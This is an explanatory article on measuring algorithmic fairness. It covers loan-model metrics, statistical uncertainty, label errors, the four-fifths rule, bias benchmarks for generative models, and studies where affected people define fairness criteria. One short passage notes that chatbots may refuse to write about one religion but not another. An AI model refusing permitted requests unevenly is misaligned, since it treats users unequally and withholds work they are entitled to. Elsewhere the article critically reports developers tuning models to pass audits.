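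So the data are consistent with anything from a 27-point disadvantage for group B to a 7-point advantage. If an auditor applies a 10-point threshold to this result, whether the model passes is close to chance.

The interval shrinks only with the square root of the sample size. To narrow it to 5 points either way, the lender would need about 1,200 applicants in each group instead of 100.

Splitting the groups makes the estimate less precise. If each group is half men and half women, comparing only the women widens the interval to about 25 points either way. Splitting the women further into three age bands leaves six or seven good applicants in each part of group B. The interval then grows to roughly 43 points either way, and the formula used to calculate it is no longer reliable with so few applicants.

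An auditor who looks at many subgroups will also find gaps that are due to chance. Splitting two groups by sex and three age bands gives 12 subgroups and 66 pairs. Even if the model treated all the subgroups alike, comparing each pair with a test that has the usual 5% false-positive rate would flag about three pairs.

Bell and colleagues point out that intersecting groups also worsen the conflict between metrics. If 40% of group B would repay, then either men and women in B both repay at that rate, or one sex repays more often and the other less. Splitting groups can therefore increase the largest difference in base rates but never reduce it. Yet auditors may need to split groups to find bias, since *Gender Shades* found its largest gap only after splitting by both gender and skin tone.

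*Applications of Risk Science to AI Fairness Evaluation* (Wilson, Kang and colleagues, 2026) reviewed studies of bias in hiring software and found that 75% of results came without any estimate of how much they might vary. Only one of 21 common metrics could express that uncertainty itself. In the paper's example, two systems both have an expected selection ratio of 0.85, just above the four-fifths threshold of 0.8, but the one whose results vary more is much more likely to fall below the threshold in practice.

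Significance tests help, but they can miss serious discrimination when a sample is small and will pick up differences too small to matter when it includes millions of people, as Raghavan and Kim (2024) explain in *Limitations of the “Four-Fifths Rule” and Statistical Parity Tests for Measuring Fairness*. A result of "no significant difference" in a group of 40 people is therefore weak evidence that the model treats them fairly, and the smallest minorities are most likely to get that result.

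### What if the group labels or the outcomes are wrong?

More data will not fix errors built into the records. Lenders often don't know which group an applicant belongs to, so they may guess from a name or an address. In the loan example, the approval rates were 56% and 34%, a ratio of 0.61. If the lender guesses correctly for 70% of people in each group, and its mistakes are unrelated to who gets a loan, then each guessed group is a 70–30 mixture of the real ones. The approval rates then appear to be 49% and 41%, the ratio rises to 0.82, and the model passes the four-fifths test even though its decisions are the same.

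Random mistakes like these hide gaps, but mistakes related to the decision can also exaggerate them. If the lender guesses from postcodes and the model also relies on them, the audit may partly compare rich and poor neighbourhoods.

Outcome labels can be just as misleading. Suppose the lender has no repayment records and trains its model on past loan officers' judgments of who was creditworthy. In group B, 50 people were creditworthy, but prejudiced officers labelled 10 of them uncreditworthy. Measured against those labels, a model that copies the officers perfectly has a true positive rate of 100% and a false positive rate of zero in both groups. It passes equal opportunity, equalized odds and predictive parity, even though it refuses one in five of the creditworthy people in B.

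COMPAS has a version of this problem. Kleinberg and colleagues describe such tools as predicting future arrest, which is not the same as future crime. If police arrest members of one group more readily for the same conduct, the base rates of 51% and 39% partly reflect differences in policing. The formula would still hold for arrests, but it would no longer show that differences in the groups' behaviour make unequal errors unavoidable.

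Adjusting data to make groups look alike can leave a disparity that the usual fairness metrics miss. *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (2026) describes an experiment by Sariola and colleagues, who resampled hiring data so that both groups had the same base rate. The usual metrics then indicated parity, but data from an audit study, an experiment in which researchers typically send employers matched applications from different groups, still showed a disparity of about 10%.

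### Who is missing from the data?

A lender sees repayments only from the people it approved. How much damage this selection bias does depends on how the lender chose them. *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness* (Pfohl, Harris and colleagues, 2025) shows when a model trained on a selected group remains correct for everyone else.

If past loan officers used only information in the file, approved and refused applicants with identical files should repay equally often. An ideal model trained on the approved applicants will give correct repayment probabilities for both groups, although its average error rates may change.

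However, testing a model on past borrowers can miss errors if officers also relied on something outside the file that predicts repayment. Suppose that 70% of all applicants with a certain file would repay, in each group. Officers approved everyone in group A with that file, but in group B they approved only those who impressed them at an interview, and 90% of these repaid. A model that uses group as an input will learn to predict 90% for group B applicants with this file. That prediction looks correct when tested on past borrowers, but it is 20 percentage points too high for new applicants. The error can't be found from the borrowers' records alone, so somebody has to know how the officers made their decisions.

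### Can a model be accurate and still have unequal error rates?

Pfohl and colleagues argue that performance will usually differ between groups even with complete records, correct labels and the best possible model, so a gap doesn't prove that the model is at fault.

They use causal diagrams, which show what influences what in the data. In one of their cases, called covariate shift, the groups differ in their circumstances, but people in the same circumstances have the same chance of the outcome regardless of group. Suppose the circumstance is a loan applicant's savings, and in both groups 80% of applicants with high savings repay and 20% of those with low savings do. In group A, 80 of 100 applicants have high savings, while in group B 20 of 100 do. The model predicts these probabilities exactly and approves everyone with high savings.

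| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Approved and would repay | 64 | 16 |
| Approved and would default | 16 | 4 |
| Refused but would have repaid | 4 | 16 |
| Refused and would have defaulted | 16 | 64 |
| True positive rate | 94% | 50% |
| False positive rate | 50% | 6% |
| Precision | 80% | 80% |

The model treats applicants with the same savings alike, but it rejects half of the good applicants in group B and only 6% of those in group A, because those are the shares with low savings. To raise B's true positive rate to match A's 94%, the lender would have to approve about 70 of B's 80 low-savings applicants, and 56 of those 70 would default.

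Error rates depend on how many people lie far from the cut-off as well as on where the cut-off is, a problem statisticians call infra-marginality. Grossman, Nyarko and Goel (2024) raise it in *Reconciling Legal and Empirical Conceptions of Disparate Impact* as an objection to a popular economic test for disparate impact, which compares the error rates of a majority and a minority.

Pfohl and colleagues recommend adding a weighted comparison to the usual one. The auditor takes the whole population and weights it so that its mix of savings matches group B's, with 20% high and 80% low. The true positive rate in this weighted population is

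$$\frac{0.2 \times 0.8}{0.2 \times 0.8 + 0.8 \times 0.2} = 50\%$$

That equals group B's rate, so the difference in savings accounts for the entire gap. If group B's rate had been 40%, something other than savings would be involved. People in B might repay at different rates from people in A with the same savings, in which case a model that uses the applicant's group could predict repayment better. Raghavan and Kim note that employers mostly avoid such models because they fear that using a protected feature is itself discrimination.

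An auditor can also choose weights that match the groups on the true outcome or the model's score instead of savings. The choice should depend on what is known about how the data was generated. Matching on the score tests whether people with the same score are equally likely to repay, regardless of group.

In simulations with 20,000 test cases each, the weighted comparisons mostly behaved as the theory predicted. Pfohl and colleagues then tried them on US census data, comparing racial and ethnic groups. Differences in people's recorded circumstances explained much of the performance gap between groups in predicting whether someone earned over $50,000. They explained less of the gap in predicting who had public health insurance, and for that task a model that was given people's race or ethnicity did better for nearly every group.

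A serious limitation of the method is that it cannot distinguish a gap that even the best model would have from one caused by a bad model. In the savings example, a poor model that used only savings and approved the wrong people would still pass the weighted comparison, because its decisions would be equally poor for both groups. The weighted figures supplement the ordinary ones, and a company that reported only the weighted figures could hide a great deal.

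### Why is the four-fifths rule a poor general test?

The number 0.8 has no scientific basis. In the 2024 version of their paper, Watkins and colleagues trace it to guidance that California issued in 1972. According to an account from a meeting of its drafters, some wanted 70% and others 90%, so they compromised on 80%. They also wanted a quick check because they could not expect state staff to run statistical tests. When federal agencies adopted it, the EEOC faced up to 80,000 investigations a year and needed a way to decide which to pursue. Wilson and colleagues know of no evidence that 0.8 identifies unfairness better than 0.7 or 0.9 would.

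The four-fifths rule was meant only for sorting employment complaints. Watkins and colleagues note that US fair lending regulations do not mention it, so it would not have applied even to the loan model used as an example here. Fairness software has spread its use anyway. The toolkit Aequitas applied the same 0.8 limit to false positive rates and other metrics, and another toolkit described it as a legal requirement. By February 2022, people had downloaded the toolkits that Watkins and colleagues surveyed at least 600,000 times. More than half of those downloads were of Microsoft's Fairlearn, which has no recommended threshold, though Watkins and colleagues found a data scientist who wanted one and used the 0.8 from another toolkit.

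The four-fifths rule compares groups' selection rates by their ratio, which ignores sample size. Raghavan and Kim compare two firms that each hire 30% of men and 20% of women, a ratio of 0.67. One firm had 100 applicants of each sex, and the other had only 10. If the smaller firm had hired one more woman and one fewer man, the ratio would have indicated bias against men.

The four-fifths rule is also stricter for selective employers. An employer that hires 2% of white applicants and 1.5% of Black applicants fails, with a ratio of 0.75, while one that hires 90% and 73% passes, with a ratio of 0.81. With 1,000 applicants from each group, the first employer would hire 5 fewer Black applicants than white applicants, and the second would hire 170 fewer.

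The rule also doesn't measure whether the right people are selected. The lender in the original example needed 11 more approvals in group B to reach a ratio of 0.8. It could pick them at random from the 66 people it had refused, of whom 12 would repay. On average, two of the 11 would repay and nine would default. The audit result would improve even though this would hurt the lender and probably most of the new borrowers.

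Developers can also tailor a model to pass the test in less crude ways. Most models produce a score, and a vendor could choose a cut-off at which both groups pass at similar rates, even if one group fills the top of the ranking. An employer who then interviews from the top down will rarely reach the other group. Raghavan and Kim also describe firms that delete whichever data cause a gap and rebuild the model until it passes. The firms call this a good-faith effort, and it may well be one, but it also makes them harder to sue and can leave them knowing little about why the gap arose. Raghavan and Kim want developers to use their outcome data in testing as well, to check how accurate the model is for each group.

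### What is left for people to judge

The weighted comparison can show that savings explain a gap between two groups, but not that savings are a fair reason to refuse someone a loan. If people in group B have less money because banks and employers turned their parents away, auditors will disagree about whether their lower savings are an ordinary credit risk or past discrimination that the model passes on. Pfohl and colleagues assume that accurate prediction serves fairness in the cases they study, and they acknowledge that they do not provide the defence this assumption needs.

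The choice between metrics also depends on a value judgment. Smola and Smola suggest that equal error rates may matter most in criminal justice and equal selection rates in hiring. That is a reasonable starting point, but it rests on a view about what courts and employers owe people, which defendants or job applicants might not share.

Someone also has to decide whether to act on weak evidence. The lender could wait until it has 1,200 applicants from each group, but if the bias is real, it will refuse more good applicants from group B in the meantime. Or it could change the model now, at some cost, to correct a gap that may not exist. Even before the statistics are clear, it can read the files of the 12 good applicants it turned away.

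## Why is bias in generated text and images harder to measure?

A lender can eventually check a loan model's decisions against whether borrowers repaid, but generated text and images have no such outcome to check against. If a user asks a chatbot for a story about a nurse, a man and a woman are both acceptable main characters, so an auditor has no true or false positives to count for each group.

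Auditors can still look at many outputs together. A hundred stories in a row about female nurses suggest a stereotype, which a single story could not show. The auditor then has to decide what share of nurses should be female. An image generator could draw equal numbers of male and female nurses or match the proportions in the workforce, and someone could call either choice biased. Demographic parity is not a safe default, because it would require young and elderly characters to be retired equally often.

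Le Jeune, Duchesne and colleagues (2026), in *StereoTales*, looked for such patterns in 23 recent language models. They asked each model for short stories in ten languages, fixing one trait of the main character, such as religion, and leaving the model to invent the rest. Other models then extracted the character's job, income and further traits from about 650,000 stories. For each pair of traits, the researchers calculated the "lift":

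$$\text{lift}(a,b) = \frac{P(\text{trait } b \mid \text{trait } a)}{P(\text{trait } b)}$$

If 10% of all characters work in the arts but 30% of non-binary characters do, the lift is 3. The researchers kept the 1,580 pairs that were statistically significant and had a lift of at least 2.

All 23 models linked non-binary characters with creative jobs, and 12 linked Jewish characters with finance. The same calculation also linked farming with the countryside and old age with retirement. Because the lift can't distinguish harmful stereotypes from facts, the researchers asked 247 people in the UK to rate the associations. Based on those ratings, about 15% were harmful.

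### Defining a concept before counting it

People who rate harm need to agree on what they are rating. Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that AI developers usually skip this step and go straight from a vague idea to a test. Wallach and colleagues see evaluating generative AI as a social science measurement problem. Social scientists have spent decades measuring concepts such as democracy and ideology, which nobody can observe directly and which people define differently.

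Wallach and colleagues adapt a four-level scheme. The *background concept* is everything people might mean by a word. The *systematized concept* is one explicit definition, tied to things an observer can see. A *measurement instrument* is a dataset, metric, benchmark, tool or set of annotation instructions based on that definition. The *measurements* are the resulting scores.

Their main example is text that demeans social groups. A team might start by choosing which groups to cover, such as women, people over 40 and disabled people. It might then define demeaning text as text with "dehumanizing or offensive associations", or text that threatens people's sense of security or dignity. Annotators could still disagree about what is offensive.

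*Taxonomizing Representational Harms using Speech Act Theory* (Corvi, Washington and colleagues, 2025) offers a tighter definition of representational harms. Speech act theory separates what someone does by saying something, such as insulting a group, from the effects of saying it. An auditor can find the insult in a chatbot's answer, but would have to study readers to learn whether it changed their beliefs.

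Corvi and colleagues define demeaning text as text that disempowers a group by presenting it as different from others. Stereotyping also treats some trait as a mark of real membership in the group, as in the claim that gay men are not very masculine. A stereotype can be flattering, neutral or hostile. Erasure ignores or denies real differences, as in the claim that bisexuality does not exist.

The next step is to list observable signs. Corvi and colleagues describe dozens of patterns in language, including comparing a group to children or animals, calling it dangerous or immoral, and urging people to avoid it. The team can then add up how often each pattern occurs in an answer. An answer that compares older workers to children twice and urges employers to avoid them once would score 3.

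This simple sum gives every pattern equal weight, and a long answer has more chances to score than a short one. The team could weight the patterns by severity or divide by length, but it would have to justify the weights.

The team needs annotators to build the instrument. Sociolinguists are good at spotting the patterns, members of the groups know from experience what demeans them, and crowdworkers are cheapest but need more training. The annotators need written guidelines with examples and counterexamples, and a trial run to expose ambiguities. The team also needs a sample of answers that reflects how people use the system.

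Finally, the team has to check that its scores mean what it claims they mean. This property is called validity, and Wallach and colleagues list seven ways to examine it.

| Type of validity | What the team checks | Example for demeaning text |
|---|---|---|
| Face | Whether the method looks reasonable | A colleague notices that the patterns leave out slurs |
| Content | Whether the definition and instrument cover the right things | Disabled people say that calling them "inspirational" belongs on the list |
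| Convergent | Whether scores agree with trusted measures of the same thing | Annotators' counts match those of software trained to find the same patterns |
| Discriminant | Whether scores differ from measures of other things | Scores do not simply track angry or negative text |
| Hypothesis | Whether scores fit what is already known | Answers with high scores draw more complaints |
| Predictive | Whether scores predict related facts | High scores help predict which prompts mentioned one of the groups |
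| Consequential | What happens when people use the scores | A filter blocks disabled users who want help writing about their lives |

The "inspirational" example comes from the researchers' own work in industry. A team without disabled members could easily miss it, because the word is a compliment in most settings. Even a detailed scheme leaves some cases between categories. Corvi and colleagues list glorifying a group as a way of demeaning it, but elsewhere in the paper they treat inspirational portrayals of disabled people as stereotyping.

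### Tests that measure something else

Many popular bias tests skipped these steps. Wallach and colleagues criticise StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs, two widely used collections of stereotypes, for not telling their crowdworkers exactly what a stereotype is. The workers had to decide for themselves whether a statistically true generalisation counts as one.

Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, checked convergent and discriminant validity by running 53 models on 56 benchmarks and comparing the rankings. Two benchmarks that both measure bias should rank the models similarly, but rankings on bias benchmarks often agreed weakly or not at all.

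One of the benchmarks was BBQ, a set of multiple-choice questions about social situations. In a typical item, Maria and John often go to the gym together, and the model has to say who is strong. The right answer is that nobody can tell. A biased model might choose John, but so might a model that reasons badly. Models' rankings by BBQ accuracy matched their rankings on reasoning tests more closely than their rankings on other bias tests.

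In another test, DecodingTrust-Fair, a model predicts from a list of characteristics whether someone earns over $50,000. Its score depends on demographic parity, which means predicting high earnings at the same rate for each group. A model that knows more about real income inequality may predict larger gaps between groups and so score worse. Models' rankings on this test followed their general knowledge more closely than their rankings on other bias tests.

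The design of a test also mattered more to a model's ranking than the group it concerned. A model's gender-bias ranking on one benchmark predicted its racial-bias ranking on the same benchmark much better than it predicted its gender-bias ranking on a different one. This is hard to explain if the benchmarks measure gender bias and racial bias themselves.

Developers rely on these tests when they release models. Desai and colleagues examined 11 commercial releases between April 2025 and March 2026. Three reported BBQ accuracy, and for two of those it was the only bias test. Le Jeune and colleagues note that Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, scored 99.7% on BBQ. Yet every model they tested produced at least 20 harmful associations when it wrote stories.

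### One model, opposite verdicts

Scores also depend on how the auditor phrases the request. In *Position* (a separate paper from the other one with that title), Vladimirova, Franceschi and Issenhuth (2026) asked one small language model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, to write about Christian and Muslim men and women in four occupations. They used four kinds of prompt and counted how often the text contained words linked to stereotypes.

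| Kind of prompt | Highest rate of stereotype words for any group |
|---|---|
| Description of a job applicant | 6.5% |
| Continuation of a story | 23% |
| Notes on a workplace incident | 13% |
| Memo from a human resources department | 4% |

An auditor who flags any rate above 5% would fail the model on stories and pass it on memos. The highest rate also varied by chance, from 9.4% to 12.5%, when the researchers changed only the random seed.

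Some of this variation is probably real. A story gives a model more room for stereotypes than a memo does, and a company selling memo-writing software has good reason to test memos. But the auditor would be wrong to present either result as a measure of the model's fairness in general. Counting words is also crude, since a story can mention a stereotype in order to reject it.

Small changes in prompt wording can also affect generated images. Vladimirova and colleagues cite evidence that changing "a person" to "one person" in a prompt altered the mix of people that two well-known image generators produced. Auditors also have to guess the gender or ethnicity of the people shown, because those people are not real and cannot say how they identify.

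Refusals also make bias harder to measure. A chatbot that declines to write about one religion but not another treats users unequally, even if everything it writes is harmless. Many auditors discard refusals as missing data, so they overlook this difference.

Vladimirova and colleagues conclude that unfairness in generative models persists mainly because evaluations are too inconsistent for later work to rely on. They propose a "Fairness Card", a short report to accompany any claim about a model's fairness. It would list the prompts, settings, groups, scoring method, treatment of refusals and any thresholds. Critics could reply that biased training data is the real cause, but the researchers answer that without a reliable test, nobody can tell whether better data has helped. Critics could also object that developers will treat the card as a formality. The researchers admit that a developer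 could still choose prompts that make a model look fair, and that the card would not settle what counts as harm.

Measuring bias helps people choose between remedies. Le Jeune and colleagues found that forbidding stereotypes in the prompt tended to reduce harmful associations, while asking for diverse and inclusive characters made little difference, which few people would have guessed without a test. Still, calling evaluation the main problem seems too strong, since even a perfectly documented test does not make a model less biased.

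### Why practitioners avoid public tests

Harvey, Sheng and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding and Meeting Practitioner Needs When Measuring Representational Harms*, interviewed 12 practitioners who evaluate systems built on large language models. The practitioners worked at large technology companies, AI start-ups, other large companies and a non-profit. All had run into problems that kept them from using public instruments, and no more than two of them used any one instrument.

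Some instruments were not useful. An earlier paper on the same interviews, *Gaps Between Research and Practice When Measuring Representational Harms* (2024), reports that 11 of the 12 practitioners raised doubts about the instruments' validity. One had examined a dataset meant to reveal gender bias in hate-speech detectors and found that many samples merely contained words about gender. Another said that every public benchmark the team used had a few rows that made no sense, which cast doubt on the rest.

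Half the practitioners worried that models had already seen public test questions during training, so a good score might reflect memorization. Others found the tests too general. A list of racial stereotypes may have little to do with what goes wrong in a workplace assistant or customer-service chat.

Practitioners also had trouble interpreting and acting on the scores. One said that "you end up with a number" and then have to decide when it becomes a problem. Several gave low priority to measuring harms they had no clear way to fix.

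Practitioners could not or did not use some other instruments that might have been useful. One company had promised customers that their data would not leave its systems, which ruled out some external tools. Licences prevented the use of certain datasets. Some teams had no time to search for a suitable test and wrote their own. One employer preferred a short list of checks, "the 30 cases that should not fail if we change anything", but nobody knew how to reduce a large benchmark to a list that short. Some managers thought modern chatbots were so unlikely to produce demeaning text that measuring it was a waste of effort.

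Harvey and colleagues recommend that designers first define the concept they want to measure, then publish evidence that their instrument measures it validly. Designers should also explain what a score of 0.3 or 0.8 means and show how known datasets score. Instruments should be open to modification and made of separate parts, so that a company can run them on its own computers and add its own data. The company needs to check validity again after each change. Employers and regulators would have to address the lack of time and incentives.

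These remedies address the complaints, but Harvey and colleagues did not test them. The interviews date from mid-2024, and people who had struggled with public tests were probably more willing to talk. The researchers emailed 73 practitioners they did not know and got one interview. Hanna Wallach co-wrote this study, the 2025 position paper, the work on speech acts and the comparison of benchmarks, so the four are not independent. Vladimirova and colleagues, who work at the advertising company Criteo, reached similar conclusions about inconsistent tests.

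### Can a flawed benchmark still rank systems?

Outsiders can't compare systems when each team writes its own private test, but they can with a public benchmark, even a poor one, because every system answers the same questions. Moritz Hardt makes a general case for this in the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems' *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*. In image recognition, models' accuracy changed a great deal from one dataset to another, but their ranking stayed much the same. Researchers built a deliberately messy dataset, as unlike the standard one as possible, retrained the main models on it and got the same ranking.

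If bias tests worked like that, a company could use BBQ to choose the less biased of two chatbots without trusting either score. But Hardt warns that this stability has not carried over to language models, because each one trains on different and usually undisclosed data. A worse model may do better on a test because its training prepared it better for that test. Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026) address this in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings* by giving every model the same extra training before comparing them. This suits a comparison of potential ability but is less suitable for a bias audit, which concerns the system people actually use. The extra training could change the behaviour the auditor wants to measure.

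The weak agreement that Desai and colleagues found is a more direct problem, because the choice of benchmark can change which chatbot looks less biased. They caution that each benchmark may capture a different, legitimate aspect of bias. If so, a benchmark can't show that one system is less biased overall, but it can still support a narrow comparison, such as whether a new version of a system does worse than the old one on the same questions.

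### What can human judges settle?

People notice harms that a fixed list leaves out, as disabled people did with the word "inspirational". They can also tell when members of a group are using a slur about themselves with pride, which checking text against a list of banned words can't detect. Wallach and colleagues want members of affected groups to help with the definition while it is still in plain language, since few people outside the field can critique a scoring script.

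Models are an imperfect substitute for human raters. Le Jeune and colleagues had the 23 models rate the same associations as the British panel. The two sets of ratings broadly agreed, with a correlation of 0.62. But the models rated stereotypes about age, religion, income and immigration status as less harmful than the panel did, and stereotypes about gender as more harmful.

The panel's verdicts depended on who was on it. About eight people rated each association from 1 to 5, and the researchers counted it as harmful if the median was at least 4. If two of the eight belong to the group the association is about and rate it 5, while the other six rate it 2, the median is 2 and the association is not counted as harmful.

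Le Jeune and colleagues deliberately chose a panel from one country because they expected groups with opposing views to produce polarised ratings. This gave them a consistent standard, but it avoided the disagreement instead of resolving it. They acknowledge that British raters, about 90% of them white, probably missed stereotypes that people elsewhere would recognise. This matters because roughly half of a model's harmful associations appeared in no more than two of the ten languages.

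More raters would not necessarily help. If some disabled people find "inspirational" patronising and others like it, a larger survey will measure the split more precisely without showing which side is right. An auditor can report each group's ratings separately so that readers see the disagreement, but a filter either blocks the sentence or lets it through, so whoever runs the system has to decide whose view to follow.

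## What do affected people count as unfair when they set the test?

Experts normally decide what counts as unfair by choosing the features to protect, the metric and the threshold. Luo and colleagues at the University of Glasgow and Fujitsu let potential borrowers with no AI training make all three choices.

### Borrowers as auditors

The team recruited 30 people of ten nationalities, and each spent nearly two hours with a researcher. Participants examined a model that sorts loan applicants into good and bad credit risks. The researchers had trained it on the German Credit dataset, a standard dataset of 1,000 applicants with 20 features each, such as savings, job and whether the applicant had registered a telephone number. The model classified 76% of the 200 test applicants correctly. Participants did not learn how it would rate them, because people tend to judge a system as fairer when it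 favours them.

Participants first chose the features that mattered for fairness and ranked them. For each feature, they then picked a metric from a menu of eight, explained in the software with charts and individual cases, or described their own. For each feature-metric pair, they set a threshold between 0% (no unfairness) and 100%. Finally, a researcher told them that metrics can conflict and let them change their ranking.

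The results cover 26 of the 30 people. Luo and colleagues left out four who thought a fair model was one that judged an applicant's ability to repay, and some answers from three others who wanted certain features removed from the model. They did so because the study examined the fairness of a model's results, not how the model should work.

### What they chose to protect

On this dataset, experts usually check only age, gender and whether the applicant is a foreign worker. The participants chose an average of 6.15 features each, and between them they chose all 20 except the size of the loan.

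| Feature | People who chose it, out of 26 | A common choice of metric | Average threshold for that choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 21 | Their own metric | Varied |
| Foreign worker | 21 | Equalized odds | 3.2% |
| Age | 20 | Counterfactual fairness | 6% |
| Telephone | 15 | Counterfactual fairness | 4.75% |
| Dependents | 12 | Conditional statistical parity | 3.5% |
| Purpose of the loan | 10 | Their own metric | Varied |

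Sixteen people said that features such as age have nothing to do with repaying a loan, and twelve objected to judging people by traits they were born with or labels they carry. People also made the first argument about features the law does not protect. One called the use of telephone numbers "just nonsense". Another thought lenders should not rank one loan purpose above another.

The participants added features to the legal list but also left some off. Five left out gender, five left out foreign worker status, and some left out age. Ten changed their ranking after working with the metrics, most by moving a single feature. One replaced credit history with age after deciding that lenders could properly consider credit history but not age.

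### Which metrics they picked

The 26 people produced 128 feature-metric pairs. They chose counterfactual fairness 31 times, a metric of their own 28 times and equal opportunity 20 times. Nobody chose demographic parity, which experts use more than almost any other metric. Twenty people used different metrics for different features, while experts often apply one metric to every feature.

People who chose counterfactual fairness wanted to be sure that an irrelevant detail had no influence. One said that changing an applicant's age "shouldn't change things". Most of the custom metrics combined two existing ones. For example, two people wanted the model to give an applicant the same answer regardless of how many dependents they had, and to approve good borrowers at the same rate regardless of that number.

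Conditional statistical parity compares approval rates only among applicants who are alike in some relevant way. One participant, imagining themselves as a bank's owner, wanted to check the salary or savings of an applicant with many dependents. If the metric compares applicants with similar savings, the earlier model that approved everyone with high savings and nobody else would pass perfectly, even though it rejected half the good borrowers in one group and only 6% in the other.

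The thresholds look much stricter than the usual allowance of 10 percentage points, but they are hard to compare because the percentages measure different things. A 5% threshold for counterfactual fairness means that one applicant in 20 would get a different decision if the feature changed, while a 5% threshold for equal opportunity means a 5-point gap between two groups' true positive rates. Thresholds for custom metrics ranged from 0.5% to 40%.

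Strict thresholds are also hard to test. The lender in the original loan example would need about 3,000 applicants in each group, instead of 100, to measure the gap in true positive rates to within 3.2 points.

### When people write their own criteria

A menu of metrics limits what people can ask for. In *Empowering Affected Individuals to Shape AI Fairness Assessments*, Luo, Ghanta and colleagues (2026) therefore asked 18 people what fairness meant to them, using the same credit data, before explaining the eight standard metrics. Participants used software to turn their ideas into exact criteria. If the software could not express an idea, a researcher wrote the code on the spot.

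Most participants tried to imagine the biases other people might face, and five drew on their own disadvantages. One of the five blamed an earlier refusal on being an immigrant. Some participants chose the features and also redefined the groups. One, for example, wanted to protect applicants over 65 as well as those under 25, the only age group experts usually protect in this dataset.

The 18 people wrote 47 criteria. Fifteen of the criteria applied a standard metric unchanged, and 13 of those concerned features that the law does not protect, such as having an unskilled job. Eight combined standard metrics, and six were new formulas for judging results. Three people independently came up with the false negative rate, the share of good borrowers whom the model rejects, although it was not among the metrics they had seen.

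The remaining 18 criteria, from 12 people, were about procedural fairness, the way a system reaches its results. One participant wanted credit history and savings to count, gender and age to have no influence, and credit history to matter more than anything else. With $w$ for the weight the model gives a feature, the criterion is

$$\mathbf{1}\{w_{\text{history}} \neq 0,\; w_{\text{savings}} \neq 0,\; w_{\text{gender}} = 0,\; w_{\text{age}} = 0,\; w_{\text{history}} > w_f \text{ for every other feature } f\}$$

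The symbol $\mathbf{1}$ means the result is 1 if everything in the brackets is true and 0 otherwise. Suppose a model gives credit history a weight of 0.9, savings 0.4, gender 0, age 0.1 and the applicant's current account 1.1. Age has some influence and the current account outweighs credit history, so the model breaks two of the five rules and the formula gives 0.

The software was more lenient and scored a model by the share of rules it followed, here 60%. That is 40 points short of the ideal, so the model would count as unfair unless the participant had set a threshold above 40%. The weights also depend on the units. Recording the length of a loan in months instead of years shrinks its weight to a twelfth, even though every decision stays the same. An auditor therefore has to put all the features on a common scale before comparing their weights.

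### Why deleting a feature may not remove its influence

Nine of the 18 people wrote criteria that banned certain features from the model. One banned gender, foreign worker status and telephone. Computer scientists call this approach fairness through unawareness. Its well-known weakness is that other features can act as proxies, because they carry much of the same information as the banned ones. Foreign worker status, for example, can reveal race.

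Suppose a lender trains a model on the decisions of past loan officers, who approved 70% of applicants in group A and 40% in group B, wherever they lived. The lender deletes the group label but keeps each applicant's district. Most of group A lives in the west of the city and most of group B in the east.

| District | Applicants from A | Applicants from B | Approved by past officers |
|---|---|---|---|
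| West | 80 | 20 | 56 + 8 = 64 of 100 |
| East | 20 | 80 | 14 + 32 = 46 of 100 |

Officers approved most applicants from the west and refused most from the east. If district is the only useful feature left, a model trained on their decisions approves everyone in the west and nobody in the east. It approves 80% of group A and 20% of group B, a gap of 60 points, compared with 30 for the officers.

This model follows a rule against using the group label, the most common kind of procedural rule in the second study. It also passes the simple test of counterfactual fairness, the most popular metric in the first study, because changing a label that the model never sees cannot change its decision. The problem shows up in demographic parity, a metric nobody in the first study chose, where the model's ratio is 0.25.

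The lender could also delete the district, but the model might then rely on job or housing, and each deletion may remove information that helps predict repayment. One participant asked why a bank needed to collect data on gender or foreign workers at all, then conceded that it might want the data later for statistics. An auditor also needs this data to compute statistics.

People who want a feature removed may want something other than equal outcomes. Someone who thinks a telephone number is no basis for refusing a loan gets what they want when the lender stops using it, whatever happens to approval rates. The proxy problem therefore counts against deletion only as a way to equalise outcomes.

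Eight of the 18 participants also wrote criteria that covered both process and results. One required the model to satisfy both counterfactual fairness and demographic parity for gender. For the groups in the example, the model would pass counterfactual fairness but fail demographic parity, so requiring both catches the proxy. But only two participants combined those two metrics.

### Marking decisions instead of choosing metrics

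An earlier approach asked people to judge individual decisions without using metrics. In *Human-in-the-loop Fairness* (Taka, Nakao and colleagues, 2023), 58 people without an AI background spent 20 minutes reviewing loan decisions and marking them as fair or unfair. They could also change how much weight the model gave to each feature. The researchers reversed the decisions marked as unfair, added these cases to the training data and retrained the model.

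Those participants never saw the effect of their feedback. In a second study with 66 people, the software retrained a model as they worked and showed them how the fairness figures for gender, age and marital status had changed. The table compares the original models with models retrained on everyone's "unfair" marks. Each ratio is the lowest group approval rate divided by the highest, so 1 means equal rates.

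| Measure | First study: before | After | Second study: before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 66.6% | 65.0% | 69.9% | 69.2% |
| Ratio for gender | 0.76 | 0.77 | 0.85 | 0.83 |
| Ratio for marital status | 0.65 | 0.68 | 0.71 | 0.75 |
| Ratio for age | 0.46 | 0.47 | 0.68 | 0.63 |

In the first study, accuracy fell slightly and all three ratios improved by only a few hundredths. The ratio for age stayed far below four-fifths. Gaps in true positive rates narrowed, but the gap in precision between men and women widened.

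In the second study, the ratios for gender and age got worse even though participants could see the fairness figures. When the researchers also applied the weights participants had suggested, the ratios dropped to 0.78 for gender and 0.53 for age. The two studies began with different models and training data, so comparing them cannot show that the feedback screen caused the difference. Taka and colleagues also trained a separate model for each person in the second study. On average, those models had slightly smaller gaps in error rates between age groups, but this improvement disappeared when the researchers pooled everyone's feedback.

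Some participants made fairness worse by every measure. In the first study, feedback from about a quarter of participants lowered the gender ratio of their own models. Taka and colleagues warn that a hostile participant could add bias deliberately, but note that which feedback counts as bad depends on the metric.

Many participants were probably pursuing a different idea of fairness. In the first study, 39 people changed the weight on car ownership, mostly reducing it, while 28 changed the weight on gender. Someone who calls a refusal unfair because the applicant has a steady job may unintentionally worsen the balance between men and women. The researchers had to guess at participants' motives because an "unfair" mark doesn't include a reason, whereas people in the 2026 studies stated their motives directly.

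Participants in the second study also rated the task as mentally demanding, and in 17 comments they complained of too much information or too little time. Taka and colleagues recommend allowing at least an hour.

### Noticing harm in government systems

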